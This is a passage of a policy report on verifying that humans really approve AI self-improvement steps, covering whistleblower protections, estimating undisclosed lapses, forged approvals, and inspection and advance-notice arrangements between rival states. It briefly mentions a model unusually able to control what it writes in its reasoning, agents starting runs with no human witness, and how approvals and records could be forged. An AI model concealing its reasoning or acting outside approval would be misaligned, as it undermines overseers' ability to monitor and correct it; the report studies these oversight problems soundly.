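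The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. OpenAI has continued the work, and signed a new agreement with METR in November. There is no public evidence that the dismissals explain the limits on access that Mowshowitz criticized.

### Whom does SB 53 protect?

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting safety problems. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

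That list does not include outside evaluators or foreign governments, so the provision would not protect an engineer who told METR about an unapproved training run, even if her company had invited METR in. It may not protect the three OpenAI researchers either, since their letter doesn't describe reporting to a regulator or claim that the company punished them for reporting a violation internally. Other employment laws might still apply.

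The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety researchers would normally qualify, but the people most likely to notice an unapproved run may not. For example, an engineer who maintains the job scheduler might see 2,000 chips in use with no approval number but not be covered.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law does not require a human to approve each improvement, but it does require large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so skipping an approval would be a violation if the framework called for one. Otherwise, the employee would have to connect the missing approval to a catastrophic risk,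 which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That would be hard if the improvement had only made a coding model somewhat better.

A state that wanted employees to report missing approvals could fix much of this with small changes. It could require frameworks to include an approval rule, protect anyone who works on the company's models or computers, and add appointed auditors to the list of people employees can safely report to.

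### Who is in a position to notice?

Companies can describe their own lapses in the most detail because they have the data. Only Google, for example, could have compared its faulty run with a similar one. But companies also choose what to publish, and a mistake in a small run outside any product is relatively easy to admit. The same mistake in training a model with a billion users would matter far more, and managers would have stronger reasons to keep it quiet. Companies can also publish statements that are true but incomplete, as METR found when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

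Someone who knows which documents to request can discover a lapse quickly. In the Indian case, a director at either company could have asked for the board's written clearance for the test. If The New Yorker's account is right, there was none. But the director would first have needed to know that the test was happening.

Employees may know about an unapproved test or training run even if it appears in no official record. In the drug industry, an executive played an important part in exposing Ranbaxy's false test dates. Employees may become a weaker source of evidence as AI companies hand more work to agents. People involved in a secret test in 2022 could later talk to journalists, but if an agent starts a run overnight and another agent uses the result, there may be no human witness. An agent could report the run, but a company can more easily replace an agent that keeps reporting problems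 than silence a former employee.

Outside evaluators can work quickly once they have access. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and METR published a detailed report in late August. However, OpenAI already knew about the incident, and investigating a known incident is easier than finding one that nobody has noticed. METR also depended on insiders. Korbak was its technical contact, and the researchers' letter describes close communication with outside investigators as essential to building trust. Fear among employees can therefore weaken an outside investigation as well as discourage whistleblowers.

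Outsiders harmed by an AI company's mistake may have evidence of it. Hugging Face, for example, runs its own servers, so OpenAI doesn't control all the logs of the break-in. An unapproved improvement usually leaves no victim with such evidence. Bing users in India received answers from GPT-4, but they couldn't tell from an answer which model had written it or whether a safety board had reviewed that model.

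### Why known cases don't give the rate of lapses

It would be tempting to count the known lapses and conclude that they are rare. But suppose a company has N lapses, and each has a chance d of becoming public. The expected number of known lapses is

K = N × d

Four known lapses could mean that there were 8 and half became public, or that there were 400 and only 1% did. If the company took 10,000 improvement steps, the lapse rate would be 0.08% in the first case and 4% in the second. The public doesn't know what share of lapses becomes public, and companies don't publish the number of steps they take.

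A clean record is also weak evidence. If a company has had 30 lapses and each has a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that nobody outside has heard of any is

0.95^30 ≈ 21%

Comparing companies by their known lapses could rank them in the wrong order. A company with 40 lapses that publishes half of them would have 20 on its record. A company with 400 that publishes 1% would have four and would look much safer. The same problem affects comparisons over time. Suppose better audits raise the chance of discovery from 2% to 20%, while the true number of lapses falls from 200 a year to 60. Known lapses would triple, from 4 to 12, even though the company had become much more careful.

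Some kinds of lapse are also more likely to be discovered than others. None of these cases involves an engineer who signed without reading, although mortgage companies and a health insurer have had serious trouble with careless signing. AI companies may be better at avoiding it, but outsiders would also find it much harder to notice than a test on the public.

Some problems stay hidden until somebody invents a way to measure them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Whoever approved the model couldn't have considered the result, though this was not an approval lapse.

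The record of recent years is especially incomplete because lapses take time to come to light. If detailed accounts typically take three years to appear, as in the Indian case, many lapses from 2026 will not become public until about 2029. Agents have only recently taken over much of the work at leading companies, so some of the known cases date from when people still did most of it.

To estimate the rate of lapses, a verifier needs a random sample of improvement steps, including steps that nobody has complained about. Comparing two independent lists can give a rough estimate of how many models are missing from a company's registry, but it wouldn't work well for lapses. There are too few cases, and the channels that reveal them are not independent, because employees talk to journalists and help evaluators.

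Known cases are still useful for designing the checks to run on that sample. The Indian test is a reason to compare the date of each approval with the date of first use, and Google's mistake is a reason to test what a scoring program can see. A regulator could encourage companies to report more lapses by imposing smaller penalties for those disclosed within, for example, 30 days. This would also give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, though they would probably still be slowest to report the most embarrassing ones.

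## What could a foreign state confirm?

A foreign state usually can't order a company to provide a random sample of its improvement steps, and the company's government may help forge the records. That government can order a timestamping service on its territory to sign a false time, watch employees who might talk, and prosecute any who do. Most checks on a company depend on nobody this powerful helping it cheat.

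Inspection also exposes secrets. If an American auditor leaks an American company's methods, the company can sue, but it has little recourse against a Chinese inspector who has returned home. The secrets in an approval are also unusually easy to take away. The main idea of the Tuesday proposal, for example, is to give partial credit for each test passed, which an inspector could remember without copying anything.

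Forging an approval takes almost no work. The Tuesday run used 432,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $864,000 at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 chip. It also drew power for nine days. Forging its approval takes one signature. At a minute per form, a clerk could forge approvals for 10,000 runs in about 167 hours, roughly a month's work.

A rival can therefore check on large physical objects much more easily than on a person's private judgment. Baker and colleagues recommend tracking chips because they are specialized and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms take up very little. An approval takes up even less, and the most important part of it is what the engineer was thinking.

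Some limits on AI would require much less checking than an approval rule. To verify a cap on how many chips a country owns, a rival needs to rule out hidden chips but doesn't need to know what the declared ones are doing. To verify an approval rule, it needs to know what all the chips did and how people decided whether to approve each step. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that limits on AI development can be verified and independently audited. That is plausible for limits on computing, but much less plausible for a requirement that people consider each step before approving it.

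### What physical access can replace

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider how the American and Chinese governments could verify an agreement between them. Most of the methods they examine need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace unfinished technology.

Inspectors could locate chips by high-tech or low-tech methods. In the high-tech version, a chip answers signed messages from servers around the world, and the delays reveal roughly where it is. This fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and answers from elsewhere. In the low-tech version, inspectors visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart conclude that many agreements are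 probably verifiable even at short notice, given substantial political will.

Physical access would help with the parts of an approval rule that concern hardware. Inspectors could confirm that a company has 10,000 chips and not 12,000, which would make an unapproved run harder to hide. In that role they would replace a device that counts chips, but nobody is developing a device that detects whether an engineer understood a reward function. Inspectors in the building could watch her or talk to her, but would still find it hard to judge what she knows.

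Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible, after a few years of research, for the systems that existed when they wrote, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Such an agent would refuse to start the Tuesday run without an approval. The rival would still have to confirm that the company uses these agents, and the agents might accept a forged approval with a valid signature.

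### Asking the people who know

Three of the verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. All three rely on the fact that large groups are hard to keep quiet. Training a leading model has usually taken many people. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 287 people know, the chance of at least one report is

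1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

A false approval of the Tuesday run might involve only the engineer, her manager and an administrator, in which case the chance is about 3%. The real figure could be lower, because a government can choose loyal people and watch them. As agents take over more of the research, fewer people may know, although Baker and colleagues point out that data centers could still need builders and maintenance staff.

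People are more likely to reveal that a company's approvals are generally nominal than that one important approval was nominal or forged. If 100 engineers know that nobody reads the forms, and each has the same 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63%.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report, because their government may be able to read their messages. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the verifier. Every visit would last equally long, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of their visit. An employee could read the company's declarations on a computer there while a representative of each side watched her from where they couldn't see the screen. The verifier would receive a hash of the declarations to check that the company had made the same ones elsewhere.

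This arrangement could work well for part of the approval problem. The engineer would see the form for the Tuesday run and say whether she had signed it at 4:05 and whether she had read the reward function. The verifier would learn her two answers and nothing about the reward function. If an agent or an official had used her key without telling her, she would find out and could say so. If she had agreed to sign on Thursday and backdate the form to Tuesday, she would have to incriminate herself and her employer to reveal it.

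The company could send impostors instead of the real approvers. To detect this, the verifier could compare names with published papers and test whether the visitors know what their jobs require. Sending impostors would also mean that more people knew about the deception and could report it.

An engineer who reports her country's violation to a rival may face a spying charge, so the agreement would have to make such reports legal. Baker and colleagues mention asylum and financial rewards as further incentives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps secure. To discourage invented accusations, the verifier could pay only when other evidence confirms a report, though a careless review may leave no other evidence.

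Interviews can also reveal what people didn't intend to disclose. If the engineer and her manager describe the review separately, they may disagree about what she asked or which outputs she opened. But Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect secrets. An engineer can answer "yes" to "Did you examine it?" without having understood the proposal. To judge whether she understood it, an interviewer has to ask follow-up questions about the proposal, which the company wants to keep secret.

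AI auditors might eventually ease this conflict. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a human inspector, can have its memory wiped after seeing confidential material. Such a system could question the engineer in detail and give the rival only a verdict. Both states would have to trust the system, though, and the company's government would worry that it might leak the secret in disguised form.

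National intelligence doesn't depend on the other side's cooperation, and it may be the only method that could capture a candid remark. An intercepted message telling engineers to sign 50 forms by Friday would be better evidence that approval was nominal than anything in the approval log. Finding no such message would prove very little, and a state that did intercept one may not want to reveal how, so other countries would have to take its word.

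### What arms inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with suspicious hosts. It assesses whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Baker and colleagues describe several of its practices that could transfer to data centers. Inspectors read the monitoring equipment on site while the facility's owner supervises them. They also check a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. For AI, the owner could open a random sample of the inspectors' devices to look for unauthorized functions.

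American and Russian inspectors had a similar arrangement under the New START treaty of 2010. In inspections between 2011 and 2020, they could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The host could put covers over the warheads, which hid their design but still let inspectors count them.

Inspectors can't confirm that engineers carefully reviewed a proposal if the host hides its contents. They could count signatures without seeing the proposals, but engineers could produce 500 signatures with 500 careful reviews or with none. To tell the difference, inspectors need to see what the engineers examined and why they agreed.

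Nuclear inspectors can also repeat a measurement. If a facility's records don't add up, the IAEA may measure its whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive but can resolve the discrepancy. But nobody can go back and measure what the engineer understood at 4:05 on Tuesday, and she may have studied the reward function since then, perhaps because she knew an inspector was coming.

Disputes about approvals would therefore often end without a clear answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, then request more intrusive access, and in an emergency demand that the chips be switched off. A permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in arms control, could handle the first requests. But a government is unlikely to accept a shutdown because a rival doubts whether someone read 400 lines of code.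 Switching off 10,000 chips for a week would lose 1.68 million chip-hours, worth about $3.4 million at $2 an hour.

### Letting a rival see the approval happen

Instead of investigating an approval afterwards, two states could agree to make it visible when it happens. There are at least four ways to do this, and all of them give up some secrecy and some control:

| Arrangement | What a rival could confirm | Cost in secrecy | Cost in sovereignty |
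|---|---|---|---|
| A log that both states hold | The approval existed by a certain time, and nobody has changed it since | Low: possibly the number and timing of approvals | Low: neither state can stop a run |
| A foreign or international co-signer | Someone the company doesn't employ agreed to the run | High if the co-signer reads the proposal | High: the co-signer can delay or block research |
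| Advance notice of large runs | The government knew about the run before it began and accepted responsibility | Moderate: the date, place and size of large runs | Moderate: companies have to wait |
| Inspectors at the decision | Who took part, what they asked and how they answered | Very high | High: foreign officials attend company meetings |

For a joint log, the company would send the other state a hash of its approval records. The other state might infer from a sudden burst of hashes that an experiment had succeeded, but the company could prevent this by sending one combined hash every hour, whether or not anyone had approved anything. However, a government that helps with forgery can forge an approval before its hash is due, and the joint log would then preserve the forged record.

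A co-signer could refuse to sign, as the holders of outside keys could under a threshold lock. If co-signers see only a hash, they can confirm when the request arrived but not whether the run is a good idea. If they read the proposal, they learn its secrets. States might prefer a co-signer from a neutral country, much as Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Co-signers would also need a deadline, since a rival could otherwise slow research by drawing out its reviews. Even a 24-hour wait would idle the Tuesday run's 2,000 chips for 48,000 chip-hours, worth about $96,000, unless the chips were used for something else.

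Advance notice has a precedent in a 1988 agreement by the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of their long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead. A notice for the Tuesday run could give the date, the data center, the number of chips and the official responsible, without describing the reward function. It wouldn't show that the engineer had reviewed anything. But if sensors or satellites later detected a large run that nobody had announced, the rival would have evidence of a violation without seeing any approval forms. The engineer would also have a day to read the proposal instead of fifteen minutes. Small runs and changes to prompts would still go unnoticed.

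Inspectors would get the best evidence that an approval was substantive by attending the meeting where it was decided. The host could rehearse a meeting, but staff would have to be ready to explain any proposal if inspectors could choose meetings at short notice and ask their own questions. To explain a proposal convincingly, the staff would have to study it, which is most of what a substantive approval requires. They could still pretend to have the power to refuse. If a minister had already ordered the run, they might question the proposal carefully and then approve it because they had no choice.

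Advance notice is probably the best trade-off for rival states, since it reveals fairly little and other evidence can show when a notice is missing. Foreign observers would learn far more about approval by attending meetings, but the states with the most valuable research have the strongest reasons to forbid it.

### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments discussed verification repeatedly in September 2026, but mostly without mentioning human approval. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 7, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines. A week later, he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (Global Issues, 2026). Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, says Türk also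 urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification so that China and the United States can eventually make a deal.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal by leaders published on September 21, asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. It says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but doesn't mention self-improvement or say what humans should approve. That version had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,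 2026). The Finnish list didn't include the United States or China, the two countries whose consent matters most and which have more to disclose than those that signed.

The United States and China both took part in a high-level Security Council meeting on September 23. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess advanced AI and check commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. But the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

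China's statements are encouraging but general. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes President Xi Jinping calling in July for laws, technological monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". It also quotes a September document in which TC260, China's main standards body for AI, lists recursive self-improvement among the trends that require vigilance. MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI escaping human control, collected these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a balanced sample. None of the quotations includes an offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese company.

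A more specific Chinese proposal comes from a newspaper column, not the government. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), which Huxiu republished from the Economic Observer, sorts AI's role in research into five levels. Ordinary assistance would need no extra limits, while systems that propose their own hypotheses would face restricted permissions and outside tests. Systems that do most of the research would need a special license and continuous audits. At the top level, full recursive self-improvement, the proposal would in principle forbid unsupervised development and require a joint international assessment of every experiment.

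The column also calls for experiment logs that nobody can alter and human approval of all major changes. It ties approval to deployment, so read literally, it would let the company finish the Tuesday run before anyone had to approve the result. The run would probably fall in the middle of the scale, because the agent proposed the reward function but an engineer decided whether to use it. In that case, foreign experts would have no role in the assessment, and China and the United States would each rely on the other's approvers.

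A joint assessment of top-level experiments would need some international arrangement, which the American position makes unlikely for now. Two governments could agree directly on chip counts and advance notice, without a new global institution, and use their own intelligence services to look for violations. Baker and colleagues warn that states may trust a third party more than a rival to inspect them without stealing secrets. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.
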